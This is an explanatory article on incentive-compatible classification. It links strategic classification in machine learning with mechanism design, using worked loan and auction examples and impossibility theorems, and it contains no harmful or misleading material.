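# Incentive-compatible classification: mechanism design for machine learning when people can alter their data

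## Classifiers, private information and truthful rules

Incentive-compatible classification is the study of decision rules that stay accurate when the people they sort can change the data about themselves. It draws on machine learning, which fits rules to past cases, and mechanism design, a branch of economics that designs rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. Banks, employers and universities use classifiers, rules that take in data about a person and return a label such as "accept" or "reject". The person usually strongly prefers one label.

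Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, describe a lender who scores applicants on income, a credential and a self-reported figure for assets. An applicant can raise the income figure by earning more or by inflating it. Nobody can forge the credential, so getting it takes real work. The asset figure helps predict creditworthiness among honest applicants, but it is easy to misstate. In their numerical example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant who is one point short of the cutoff. The applicant could gain that point by earning the credential at a cost of 0.6 or by overstating assets at a cost of 0.2, and so overstates assets if nobody checks the form.

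### Fitting a rule to past cases

The lender starts with a training sample of past borrowers' records. Each record holds a borrower's features, written x (income, credential, assets), and a label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A classifier is a function f that turns any x into a predicted label f(x).

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out the usual way of choosing f. A loss function puts a price on each kind of mistake; in the simplest version a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs 0. The risk of f, written R(f), is its expected loss over the whole population, which under this simple loss is just its error rate. The lender cannot compute the risk, having never seen most of the population. What the lender can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over the n records in hand:

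R_S(f) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(x_i), label_i)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the function with the lowest empirical risk from a class the lender has fixed in advance. How well this works depends on the generalisation gap, R(f) − R_S(f). A rule that memorises every past borrower has zero empirical risk but may do no better than chance on the next applicant. A small gap is not enough to make a rule useful, since a rule that rejects everybody has almost no gap.

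A richer class of functions leaves more room for that kind of memorising. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this richness as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Income cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1. A cut-off can be set to accept or reject any single applicant, but if two applicants earn 40,000 and 60,000, no cut-off accepts the poorer and rejects the richer. A weighted score with a cut-off over d features has a VC dimension of d + 1, which is 4 for the lender's three features. The number of records sufficient to keep the gap below a tolerance ε grows in proportion to the VC dimension and to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples that number.

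All of this assumes that every case, past or future, is an independent draw from the same distribution. Real populations drift, as the textbook notes. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) identified a more specific problem: using the classifier can change the population. Their example is a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If an admissions office put the number of books into its formula, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number of books could then be a poor predictor of how well new applicants would do, even though the correlation was real in the old data.

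Strictly speaking, nobody in that story has lied. Hardt and colleagues use the word "gaming" for methods that give an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. The theory treats the attic of books and the inflated asset figure alike, because in both cases the classifier receives different features from those it would have received if nobody had reacted to it.

Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is a fragile defence against manipulation, because formulas leak, outsiders can infer them from the decisions, and regulations sometimes require transparency.

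### How a payment makes truth the best report

Mechanism design assumes that people react to rules. A designer wants to act on an agent's type, which is information only the agent has. The agent sends a report, which may be false. The rule, or mechanism, turns reports into an outcome and often a transfer, a payment that depends on the report. A rule is incentive-compatible, or truthful, if no agent can gain by misreporting their type. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design credits Leonid Hurwicz with introducing incentive compatibility in 1972.

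The standard example is a sealed-bid auction, analysed by William Vickrey in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Consider what a bidder who values a painting at 100 can do in two situations.

| Highest rival bid | She bids 70 | She bids 100 (the truth) | She bids 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | loses, gains 0 | wins, pays 80, gains 20 | wins, pays 80, gains 20 |
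| 110 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | wins, pays 110, gains −10 |

If she bids below 100, she can miss the chance to buy the painting for less than it is worth to her, and if she bids above 100, she can end up paying more than it is worth to her. No bid does better than 100, whatever her rivals bid, so she doesn't need to guess their bids. This is because her bid determines whether she wins but doesn't affect the price she pays if she does.

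Whether people bid honestly depends on how the payment is set. If the winner pays her own bid, a bidder who values the painting at 100 gains nothing by winning with a bid of 100, and against a rival who bids 80 she would do better to bid 81. If the winner pays nothing, every bidder names the largest number she can, and the seller learns nothing about who wants the painting.

The revelation principle is that, in the standard setting, for any rule, even one under which agents bluff, some truthful rule achieves the same result. To construct the truthful rule, the designer works out each type's best strategy under the original rule, then builds a new rule that asks an agent for their type and plays that type's strategy for them. An agent gains nothing by lying, because the new rule would then play the strategy that is best for a different type.

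For instance, if two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the winner pays her own bid, each does best to bid half her value, provided the other does the same. A rule that asks bidders for their values, gives the item to whoever reports the higher one and charges her half of it produces the same result with honest reports. The designer can therefore search only among truthful rules. However, the revelation principle can fail when some types cannot imitate others, as Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) note in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*.

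### A dictionary between the two fields

Most of the vocabulary translates directly.

| Machine learning | Mechanism design | The lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| True features | Type | The applicant's real finances |
| Features as submitted | Report | The figures on the form |
| Predicted label | Outcome | Loan or refusal |
| Classifier | Mechanism | The published score and cut-off |
| Accuracy | The designer's aim | Lending to those who will repay |
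| No counterpart | Transfer | A fee or refund that depends on the form |

Hardt and colleagues modelled classification as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds to it. The leader is the designer, named Jury, who publishes a classifier and earns the probability that its label for the altered features matches the correct label for the original ones. The follower is the applicant, named Contestant, who earns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the manipulation cost c(x, y) of showing features y when the true ones are x. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so an applicant facing rejection alters the data whenever some acceptable y has a manipulation cost below 2, and otherwise leaves the data alone.

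A hypothetical example shows how this affects ERM. Suppose the lender looks only at income, applicants repay exactly when they earn more than 50,000, and each extra 1,000 they claim on the form lowers their utility by 0.25 through trouble and risk. From honest records, ERM finds the cut-off of 50,000 and makes no errors. Once the lender publishes the cut-off, everyone who earns between 42,000 and 50,000 overstates their income to reach it, because doing so lowers their utility by less than 2.

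An applicant's best response is the most profitable report given the published rule. The effective classifier maps each applicant's true features to the label they receive after best-responding. Here it is a cut-off at 42,000, rather than the published 50,000. The strategic loss is the error rate after best responses. If a tenth of applicants earn between 42,000 and 50,000, the strategic loss is 10 per cent, while the empirical risk is zero.

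The lender could respond by publishing a cut-off of 58,000. Applicants who earn more than 50,000 would overstate their income if they needed to reach it, the rest would not find it worthwhile, and the errors would disappear. This rule is accurate but not truthful, because a creditworthy applicant who earns 53,000 gets the loan only by misreporting.

In this model, agents know the rule they face, and the designer usually knows the agents' costs and lacks only their true features. Podimata (2025) remarks in a survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, that real applicants seldom have full information about the rule. Zhang and colleagues replace costs with a given reporting structure, which lists who can pass for whom and uses x → y to mean that x can pass for y. For example, someone deep in debt and out of work cannot pass for a wealthy person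 with a secure career, however much effort they put into the form.

### What the type is about

The dictionary's entry for "type" is misleading. In an auction, the type describes what the agent wants, such as the 100 that the bidder would pay for the painting. In classification, as Zhang and colleagues stress, agents of every type typically want the same thing. Solvent and insolvent applicants both want the loan. The designer would like to treat them differently, but their types don't affect how they rank the outcomes.

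This removes the difference in preferences that made the auction work. When a painting is offered at 80, someone who values it at 100 buys it and someone who values it at 60 doesn't, so their choices reveal their types. But if a lender offers a loan to anyone who claims to be solvent, everyone makes the claim. Zhang and colleagues call the problem hopeless if every type can report every other type, because all agents would send whichever report earns the best label. A classifier can therefore learn from reports only when people differ in what they are able to report, or in how much money or effort it takes them to report it.

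Neither machine learning nor mechanism design had much reason to study this case. In *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness*, Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021) observe that machine learning has traditionally treated people as "data points without agency", while mechanism designers often assume they know people's preferences and the distribution of their information. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues also object to the common assumption that a positive label is worth the same to everyone.

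The objection applies in some settings. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. People who could work from home wanted a test, while some people on low incomes without paid leave preferred to avoid one because they feared losing their wages. For loans, assuming that every applicant prefers "accept" seems a fair approximation.

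### Applicants, label suppliers and adversaries

People can interfere with a classifier for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The applicants described so far want the loan, so they alter their own features after the lender has fitted the rule. Other people supply the labels in the training sample and can misreport them to pull the fitted model towards an answer they prefer. Podimata's survey leaves this problem to a separate literature. Adversaries want the classifier to be wrong and do not care in which direction.

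Research on adversarial examples deals with this last group, studying small changes to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a model err. The contest is zero-sum, so the designer loses whatever the adversary gains. Hardt and colleagues argue that zero-sum models fit admissions badly, since a good college and a good student both gain when the student gets in. According to *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019), even spammers aim to get their messages into the inbox, and damage to the filter is a by-product.

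Sundaram and colleagues capture the distinction with a number r for each person, which measures how much that person prefers the positive label to the negative one. Each person chooses the report that maximises r (counted only if the label is positive) minus the manipulation cost. Setting r = 0 for everyone gives ordinary learning, in which nobody has a reason to alter their data. Setting r = 1 for everyone gives the lender's problem. For an adversary, r is 1 when the true label is negative and −1 when it is positive, so each person wants the wrong label.

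In the income example, suppose instead that applicants are adversarial and can misstate their income by up to 8,000 in either direction. Someone on 55,000 would then understate their income in order to be refused. A cut-off of 50,000 would misclassify everyone between 42,000 and 58,000. Moving it to 58,000 would shift the errors to the band from 50,000 to 66,000, and no other cut-off would leave a narrower band. When applicants wanted the loan, the same move removed every error, because creditworthy applicants below the new cut-off were willing to raise their stated income to meet it. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) makes the general point that in tasks like loan approval, unqualified users act against the system and qualified ones cooperate with it.

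Ehrenberg and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained against a worst-case adversary. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. A model trained on unaltered pictures correctly classified 93.1 per cent of unaltered test pictures. A model trained against an adversary correctly classified 79.8 per cent of the same pictures, and 45.5 per cent when an adversary had altered them.

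They then tested the hardened model against opponents with narrower aims. The model's accuracy averaged 69.9 per cent when an opponent could profit from only one wrong class for each true class, and 58.5 per cent when three were profitable. Training against the opponent's actual aims recovers some of the accuracy the hardened model loses. But the designer has to know those aims at least roughly, and a model trained against the wrong ones can do worse than one trained against all possible aims.

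## Why payments do not make applicants truthful

A second-price auction gets honest bids by tying what each person pays to the reported bids. The same approach mostly fails to get honest loan applications when the lender's decision is to accept or reject. Some of the arguments for this are proofs about classifiers, while others are theorems about auctions and committees that apply to classifiers only by analogy.

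### Free reports and the constant classifier

Leave payments aside at first. Write f(x) for the probability that the classifier accepts an applicant who reports features x, so that f(x) is 0 or 1 if the rule involves no chance. Suppose that every applicant wants acceptance and that anyone can submit any report for free. If the classifier is truthful, someone whose true features are x cannot do better by reporting y, which means

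f(x) ≥ f(y).

Someone whose true features are y cannot do better by reporting x, so f(y) ≥ f(x) as well, and the two probabilities are equal. Since x and y could be any two sets of features, the classifier f is constant.

The proof holds however many features there are and however much data the lender had. Tolerating lies does not help either, because all applicants would then send the same winning report. If 70 per cent of applicants would repay, the lender can do no better than to accept everyone and be wrong about 30 per cent of them.

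Now add a payment p(x) for reporting x, and suppose the loan is worth the same amount v to everyone. Truthfulness requires

v·f(x) − p(x) ≥ v·f(y) − p(y),

and the same with x and y exchanged, so the two sides are equal. Any improvement in an applicant's chances has to come with a payment that cancels it exactly. Oddly, this means that payments can make any classifier truthful in the formal sense: charge every accepted applicant v, and charge the others nothing. All applicants then end up with zero whatever they report, so nobody gains by lying. Zhang and colleagues follow the usual convention that indifferent agents tell the truth, and under that convention the scheme counts as a success.

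A fee equal to v, the loan's value to the borrower, would leave every borrower no better off than a refusal, and the lender would have to know v exactly to set it. With a fee of 10, everyone claims to be solvent if the loan is worth 10.1, and nobody does, not even solvent applicants, if it is worth 9.9.

### Willingness to pay and merit

Real applicants differ in how much they value a loan, so a fee can separate them, but it does so by how much they want the loan rather than by whether they are qualified. Suppose qualified borrowers value the loan at 10 and unqualified ones at 12, perhaps because someone who does not expect to repay in full is getting the money more cheaply. Both groups apply at any fee below 10, only the unqualified apply between 10 and 12, and nobody applies above 12, so no fee excludes the unqualified while keeping the qualified.

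More elaborate schemes, with application fees, refunds or lotteries, run into the same obstacle. Let the rule accept people who report "qualified" with probability f_q for a payment p_q, and people who report "unqualified" with probability f_u for a payment p_u. Honest reports from both groups require

10·f_q − p_q ≥ 10·f_u − p_u
12·f_u − p_u ≥ 12·f_q − p_q.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves 2·(f_u − f_q) ≥ 0, so any truthful scheme must accept unqualified applicants at least as often as qualified ones.

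In a truthful accept-or-reject rule that does not randomise, any two reports that lead to acceptance must carry the same payment, since otherwise everyone would send the cheaper one. The same holds for any two reports that lead to rejection. Only the difference between the two payments then matters, and it acts as the price of acceptance. Applicants who value the loan at more than this price get it, and those who value it at less do not. The lender may collect hundreds of features, but a truthful rule with payments can use them only through the applicant's willingness to pay. Two people who value the loan equally get the same label even if their chances of repaying are very different, unless they are exactly indifferent at the price.

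This simple result about classifiers also shows when a price helps. If the numbers were reversed, so that qualified borrowers valued the loan at 12 and the others at 10, a fee of 11 would sort them perfectly and the lender would not need the form. A fee can still help when the link between being qualified and valuing the loan is weaker. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, and that 80 per cent of the qualified but only 30 per cent of the unqualified value the loan at more than 11. A fee of 11 then wrongly turns away 10 per cent of all applicants and wrongly accepts 15 per cent. The total error rate of 25 per cent is poor, but a constant classifier would have an error rate of 50 per cent. Some of the qualified applicants who drop out may simply have little cash.

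A similar problem arises in auctions. Mezzetti (2003), in *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, adapts an example in which two companies could drill for oil on a tract of land, and only the first knows the quantity of oil, θ. Drilling is worth 2θ to the first company and 4θ − 2 to the second, so the first should drill if θ is below 1 and the second if it is above. But because the first company's value also rises with θ, a payment large enough to make it give up the tract when θ is 1.5 would also make it give up the tract when θ is 0.5, even though it should then drill. When each agent has a single signal, payments can bring about the best allocation under a "single-crossing" condition, which requires that a change in an agent's signal affect that agent's own value more than anyone else's. The example violates this condition because the second company's value rises twice as fast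 with θ as the first's.

### Several outcomes and cyclic monotonicity

An applicant's willingness to pay for a yes-or-no decision is a single number, which is the easy case in mechanism design. When types are one-dimensional, some payment can make any rule truthful if the rule never gives a higher type less. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, credit this result to Roger Myerson's 1981 work. The problem is harder when a lender has several products to assign. For incentive purposes, an applicant's type is then a list of values, one for each product, and it may not be possible to rank one list above another.

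Jean-Charles Rochet found the condition that replaces monotonicity in 1987. Write V(t, f(s)) for the value that type t places on the outcome that rule f gives to type s. The rule is cyclically monotone if, for every ring of types t₀, t₁, …, t_M that returns to its start (t_M = t₀),

Σ [V(t_k, f(t_k)) − V(t_k, f(t_{k+1}))] ≥ 0.

For each type in the ring, the difference is the value it places on its own outcome minus the value it places on the next type's, and these differences must sum to at least zero. Some payment scheme makes a rule truthful if and only if the rule passes this test for every ring. Rochet (2024) explains in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* why a truthful rule must pass. Truthfulness means that each difference is at least as large as the type's own payment minus the next type's payment. Around the ring, each payment is added once and subtracted once, so the payment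 differences sum to zero and the value differences sum to at least zero.

The converse, that suitable payments exist whenever the condition holds, is less obvious. With finitely many types, one way to find the payments is to treat types as towns and the differences in the sum as the lengths of one-way roads, some of them negative. Each type pays the length of the shortest route from its town to one fixed town. Shortest routes exist as long as no round trip has negative length, which is the same condition.

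Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy give a small example of a rule that fails. In the version below, three applicants can get loan A, B or C. Every value is 1 higher than in the original, which avoids negative numbers without changing any of the comparisons.

| Applicant | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | The rule assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | C |

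Applicant 1 prefers applicant 2's loan by 1, so B must cost at least 1 more than A to keep applicant 1 honest. Similarly, C must cost at least 1 more than B to keep applicant 2 honest, and A must cost at least 1 more than C to keep applicant 3 honest. Together, these conditions require A to cost at least 3 more than itself, which is impossible. Prices could keep any two of these applicants honest. If only 1 and 2 existed, for example, pricing B exactly 1 above A would leave neither with a reason to lie.

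Checking every ring is laborious, but Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that checking pairs is enough when there are finitely many outcomes and the set of possible types is convex, meaning that every mixture of two possible types is also possible. Their result does not apply to the full version of the example, because its types lie along the edges of a triangle with none inside it. It also does not apply to a lender whose form consists of yes-or-no questions, because the set of types is then finite, with gaps between them.

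Rochet's theorem applies directly to classifiers with three or more labels, provided that agents value money the same way whatever label they receive. It establishes which assignments payments can support, but not whether any of them would give loans to people who will repay. The 10-and-12 example shows that they may not.

### Information that matters to someone else

Payments can induce honest reports even when agents have many features. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism generalises the second-price auction to almost any decision. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes everybody else. Each agent's payoff then rises and falls with the total, so reporting honestly is its best strategy. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, note that this works for information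 of any dimension, as long as each agent's value depends only on what that agent knows.

Lending does not meet that last condition. If a qualified borrower values the loan at 10, as before, and the lender gains 5, the loan creates a total of 15. If an unqualified borrower values it at 12 and the lender loses 20, the loan destroys 8. VCG would charge the unqualified borrower 20 for the lender's loss, and the borrower would decline because the loan is worth only 12 to them. But the lender learns how large its loss will be only from the applicant's report, so an unqualified applicant can avoid the charge by reporting "qualified". Economists call values interdependent when, as here, one party's payoff depends on information that another party holds.

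Jehiel and Moldovanu proved a theorem about a case close to the lender's, in which one agent has information that affects another's payoff but not their own, and the best decision depends on that information. No payments can then produce the best decision in every case, even if honesty only has to be each agent's best choice on average over what the other agents might know. This is because a mechanism that makes agents truthful cannot let an agent's chance of getting an outcome depend on a signal that doesn't affect that agent's own payoff. Among applicants who value a loan equally, creditworthiness is such a signal. The theorem therefore leads to the same cut-off on willingness to pay, but from a more general starting point.

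They also consider agents whose signals all matter both to themselves and to others. A truthful agent's expected payoff then depends on several signals, and its total change cannot depend on which signal changes first. They compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained is the same by every path. The best decision rule satisfies this restriction only if one signal substitutes for another at the same rate for the agent as for society, and for almost all parameter values the two rates differ.

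The best-known impossibility theorem in this area covers all deterministic decision rules, not only those that choose the best decision. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) examines which rules are ex post implementable, meaning that honesty is optimal for each agent whatever the others' information turns out to be, provided the others are honest. The theorem assumes that signals are multidimensional, values are interdependent and payments are available. Under these assumptions, for all but exceptional value functions, the only deterministic rules that are ex post implementable are constant ones, which choose the same alternative whatever the agents report.

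*Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (2006), a companion note by the same four economists, gives an example in which payments fail to make bidders truthful. Two bidders compete for an object. Each has two private signals, p and c. Bidder 1 values the object at p₁ + c₁c₂, and bidder 2 values it at p₂ + c₁c₂. Assume that one of them must get it. The price each bidder faces can depend on the other's report but not on their own.

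Take a bidder 1 who is exactly on the border between winning and losing. Raise c₁ by a tiny amount ε and lower p₁ by c₂ε. Bidder 1's value stays the same, so bidder 1 stays on the border, and bidder 2 must stay there too, because one bidder wins exactly when the other loses. But bidder 2's value has gone up by c₂ε, so bidder 2's price has to go up by the same amount. If that price rises by g for each unit of c₁ and by h for each unit of p₁, the requirement is g − c₂h = c₂, or

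g = c₂(1 + h).

Neither g nor h can depend on c₂, which is bidder 2's own information. But the same bidder 1 could be on the border against a bidder 2 with c₂ = 0.5 or one with c₂ = 0.6 and a different p₂. One price would have to satisfy the equation at both rates, which is possible only if h = −1 and g = 0. Bidder 2's price would then fall as bidder 1 wanted the object more, and the object would pass to bidder 2 at the point where bidder 1's incentives require bidder 1 to keep it, so only constant rules are left.

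How discouraging this is depends on how strictly one reads "whatever the others' information". In the same note, Jehiel and colleagues find that an ordinary second-price auction meets a slightly weaker standard, under which no bidder regrets her bid after learning the others' bids but not the signals behind them. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, objects that the theorem's scope is limited by its assumption that at least two agents care about the choice between any two outcomes. This assumption is false when a seller can keep the object, because a buyer who goes without does not care whether the other buyer or the seller has it. Under a version of single crossing, Bikhchandani constructs a non-constant truthful mechanism for such sales. It sells to a buyer only when the buyer's value is above a threshold that depends on the other buyer's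 signals, and the price is that threshold. The drawback is that the object goes unsold when the two highest values are close.

Loans look much more like Bikhchandani's private goods than like the decisions covered by the 2006 theorem. An applicant seldom cares who else gets a loan, and a lender who judges applications one at a time deals with only one reporting agent. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for ordinary classifiers. It would apply more directly if several parties, each with many-sided information, reported on a single decision that affected them all.

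Without payments, the corresponding result holds under weaker assumptions. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, show that constant rules are again the only deterministic rules that can be implemented ex post, even when each agent has just one signal. When an agent is indifferent between two options, another agent's information must be able to tip that preference, and the two agents must not entirely agree about the options in nearby states. If there are only two options, the result also covers rules that randomise.

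In their example, two people choose between a safe option worth 0 to both and a risky one worth θ₁ + ½θ₂ to the first and θ₂ + ½θ₁ to the second. Each person sees only their own θ. Suppose θ₁ = −0.2. If θ₂ = 0.6, the risky option is worth 0.1 to the first person and 0.5 to the second, so both want it. If θ₂ = 0.2, it is worth −0.1 to the first, who now prefers the safe option, and 0.1 to the second, who still prefers the risky one. If a rule chose the risky option in the first case and the safe option in the second, the second person would have a reason to report 0.6 when their θ is 0.2. To keep reports truthful, the rule must therefore make the same choice in both cases. Similar comparisons between neighbouring combinations of preferences show that it must make the same choice for every combination.

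The argument fails at two extremes. If each person's value depends only on their own signal, or if the two people always have the same preferences, a rule that chooses "risky" only when both want it is truthful. Anywhere between these extremes, however close to either, only constant rules are truthful. The basic step is that, under a truthful rule, a person who wants the same outcome in two situations cannot change the result by reporting one instead of the other. The same step proves that a truthful classifier must be constant when a single applicant wants the loan whatever the data.

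### A price for every possible report

Payments also pose a practical problem. A form with d yes-or-no questions has 2^d possible sets of answers, which is 8 for three questions and more than a billion for thirty. If each possible report needed its own payment, no lender could compute or publish the full list.

The closest theory concerns a seller of several goods who wants to maximise revenue from one buyer. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, define the menu size of a mechanism as the number of different deals it offers, where a deal specifies the buyer's chance of getting each good and the total payment. The option to get nothing and pay nothing does not count. A seller who sets a price for every bundle that can be made from k goods, without lotteries, has a menu of up to 2^k − 1 deals.

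Limiting the length of the menu can greatly reduce the seller's revenue, because a long menu lets the seller distinguish between many types of buyer. If the buyer's values for two goods are independent, selling them separately brings in at least 62 per cent of the best possible revenue. If the values are correlated, neither selling separately nor using the best menu of any fixed maximum length guarantees any positive fraction of that revenue.

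Hart and Nisan's theorem is about revenue, and a lender who wants accuracy is not trying to get the most money from each applicant. The theorem therefore does not prove that truthful classification with payments needs exponentially long price lists. For accept-or-reject decisions, a truthful deterministic rule never needs more than two prices, one for acceptance and one for rejection, even though there are 2^d possible reports.

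The complaint has more force when there are many labels or loan terms, though even then a long menu need not be complicated. *Simplicity in Auctions Revisited* (2022) points out that charging the same price for all bundles of the same size is intuitively simple, yet can produce a menu with exponentially many entries. Selling k goods separately can also create a menu that long, but k prices are enough to work out the cost of every bundle. A lender could likewise set one charge per feature and add them up. The size of the menu does not show whether such charges would give applicants an incentive to be honest.

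### Payments that wait for the outcome

All the schemes so far set the payment based on what agents report before the decision. Some months later, a lender usually also learns whether the borrower repaid.

Suppose that qualified borrowers value a loan at 10 and default 5 per cent of the time, while unqualified borrowers value it at 12 and default 60 per cent of the time. Each borrower must pledge something worth 50, which the lender keeps after a default. The expected cost of the pledge is 2.5 for a qualified borrower, which leaves the loan worth 7.5, and 30 for an unqualified one, which leaves it worth −18, so only qualified borrowers apply. Any pledge worth between 20 and 200 has the same effect. The terms are the same for everyone, but their expected cost depends on the applicant's true type, so the two groups no longer want the same thing.

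Mezzetti's 2003 paper develops this idea into a general response to the impossibility results. The designer first asks agents for their types and makes the best decision given their reports. After the decision takes effect, the designer asks the agents what it was worth to them and then settles the payments. Each agent receives the sum of the payoffs that the others report, minus a charge that does not depend on the agent's own behaviour. Each agent therefore cares about the total payoff, as under VCG, but the total now reflects the payoffs that the decision actually produced.

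One of Mezzetti's examples is structured almost like a loan. A first company privately knows the quantity of oil in a tract, q, and its own fixed cost, c. It would earn 2q − c from drilling, while a second company, with no private information, would earn q. The first should drill if q is greater than c. No payment based only on reports of q and c can ensure this. But suppose that whenever the second company drills, the first receives a payment equal to the second's realised earnings. The first then compares 2q − c with q, so it wants the right company to drill. This works even if the earnings are noisy, as loan repayments are, provided they equal q on average and both companies care only about averages.

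Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that the best decision can in general be reached if the outcome is chosen first, payoffs are then observed, and final transfers are made last. This does not contradict the earlier theorems, which exclude payments that depend on observed payoffs. According to *Implementation with Contingent Contracts*, simple linear contracts, which combine a fixed sum with a share of the observed payoff, can induce truthful reports under any decision rule for which more complicated contracts can. They can also reach the best decision without an outside subsidy.

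Other people's reports are another source of evidence. Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility theorem assumes that agents' signals are statistically independent. When the signals are correlated, a designer can check one report against another. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that payments based on such checks can achieve a great deal. Jehiel and Moldovanu are unenthusiastic about these schemes, which they find unintuitive and which may require unlimited payments.

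Of the two, payment by outcome seems meant for lending, where collateral is a familiar version of it. Even there, people who default tend to be short of money, so the lender has to take the pledge in advance, which excludes qualified applicants who own nothing worth pledging. Applicants also need a fair idea of their own chances, but lenders often use a classifier because it predicts default better than borrowers can. In Mezzetti's scheme, the agent who reports a realised payoff does equally well by lying or telling the truth, and honest reporting is only one of the possible equilibria. For a university place, the outcome may take decades to observe, and people may not agree on how to measure it. Payment by outcome also penalises bad luck as well as dishonesty. In the example, one qualified borrower in twenty loses the pledge without having misstated anything, whereas a penalty that follows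 an audit can fall only on those whose reports were false.

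## Costs of altering data as a substitute for prices

A fee that depends only on the report is the same for everyone who submits that report, but the difficulty of falsifying it differs from person to person. An applicant who earns 53,000 can perhaps report 58,000 by counting a bonus twice, while one who earns 20,000 would need a forged payslip and an employer willing to confirm it. The manipulation cost c(x, y) depends on the true features x as well as the report y, so it can be higher for an unqualified applicant than for a qualified one who submits the same report. Most research on strategic classification starts from a model by Hardt and colleagues that builds on this difference.

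### The game in full

In the idealised version of the game, the designer knows how features are distributed in the population, the correct label h(x) for every x, and the cost function c. An agent with true features x responds to the published classifier f by reporting the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is +1 or −1.

An agent who would otherwise be refused sends the accepted report with the lowest cost, if that cost is less than 2, the difference between the two labels. If the cost is exactly 2, the agent is indifferent, and the model assumes that the agent leaves the data unchanged. In papers that write the labels as 0 and 1, the threshold is 1.

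The strategic maximum is the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach once agents have best-responded to it. It can be far below 100 per cent. If altering data were free, for instance, the strategic maximum would be the accuracy of the better constant classifier.

In practice, a designer doesn't know the population or the correct labels, and has only m labelled records to learn from. In the model, these records are honest, as they might be if the designer collected them before anyone had a reason to game the rule, and the cost function is known. The designer aims to find, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample, a classifier whose accuracy after best responses is within ε of the strategic maximum.

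### Separable costs and the threshold theorem

Hardt and colleagues get their main results for costs of the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c2(y) − c1(x)),

which they call separable. The function c2 gives the expense of presenting features y, and c1 gives the head start that the true features x provide. In the simplest case the two functions are the same. A family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays for 50 more. A spammer who removes a link to malware from a message loses whatever the link would have earned. Podimata describes separable costs as suited to settings where each set of features has its own cost, whatever the agent started from. A technical condition, that every value of c1 is also a value of c2, ensures that each agent has at least one free report.

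The model depends on the floor at zero. Without it, an agent's payoff would be f(y) − c2(y) + c1(x). The last term does not vary with the report, so every agent would prefer the same report and the reports would carry no information about the agents, just as when everyone faces the same fee. With the floor, agents cannot push their cost below zero by presenting worse features. Someone far below the cutoff can make a report at zero cost and be refused, but a report that would be accepted has a high cost.

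Under separable costs, the designer needs only a threshold on c2. To prove this, let f be any classifier and let s be the lowest value of c2 among the reports f accepts.

1. An agent with true features x ends up accepted exactly when some accepted report y has c(x, y) < 2.
2. Because 0 is already below 2, the floor makes no difference to this test. The condition is c2(y) − c1(x) < 2, or c1(x) > c2(y) − 2.
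3. The accepted report that makes this easiest to satisfy is the one with the lowest c2, which is s. The agent therefore gets in exactly when c1(x) > s − 2.
4. Now replace f with the rule that accepts every report with c2(y) ≥ s. The lowest value of c2 among accepted reports is still s, so the same agents get in, and the strategic loss is the same.

With payments, applicants chose the cheapest report that led to acceptance, so only one price mattered. Agents who alter their data likewise choose the cheapest accepted report, so the designer gains nothing from an elaborate boundary. However, the cheapest accepted report now costs different agents different amounts.

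### Two features that become one score

Suppose a lender looks at two features. Raising feature 1 costs an applicant 0.1 per unit and raising feature 2 costs 1 per unit, so the cost of going from x to y is

max(0, 0.1·(y1 − x1) + (y2 − x2)).

This cost is separable, with c1 and c2 both equal to the score s = 0.1·x1 + x2. If the creditworthy applicants are those whose true score is above 5, the lender should publish a cut of 7. An applicant with a true score of 5.5 pays 1.5 to reach it, and one on 4.5 would have to pay 2.5 and doesn't bother. The effective classifier is then a cut at 5, with no errors. (The rule is not truthful, and whether a truthful one could do as well is a separate question.)

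Two applicants with features (50, 1) and (10, 5) both have a score of 6. The first can match the second's features by reducing feature 1 by 40 units, which saves 4, and increasing feature 2 by 4 units, which costs 4. The total cost is zero, and so is the cost of the reverse change. If a classifier accepts either report, both applicants can send it, so no classifier can tell them apart.

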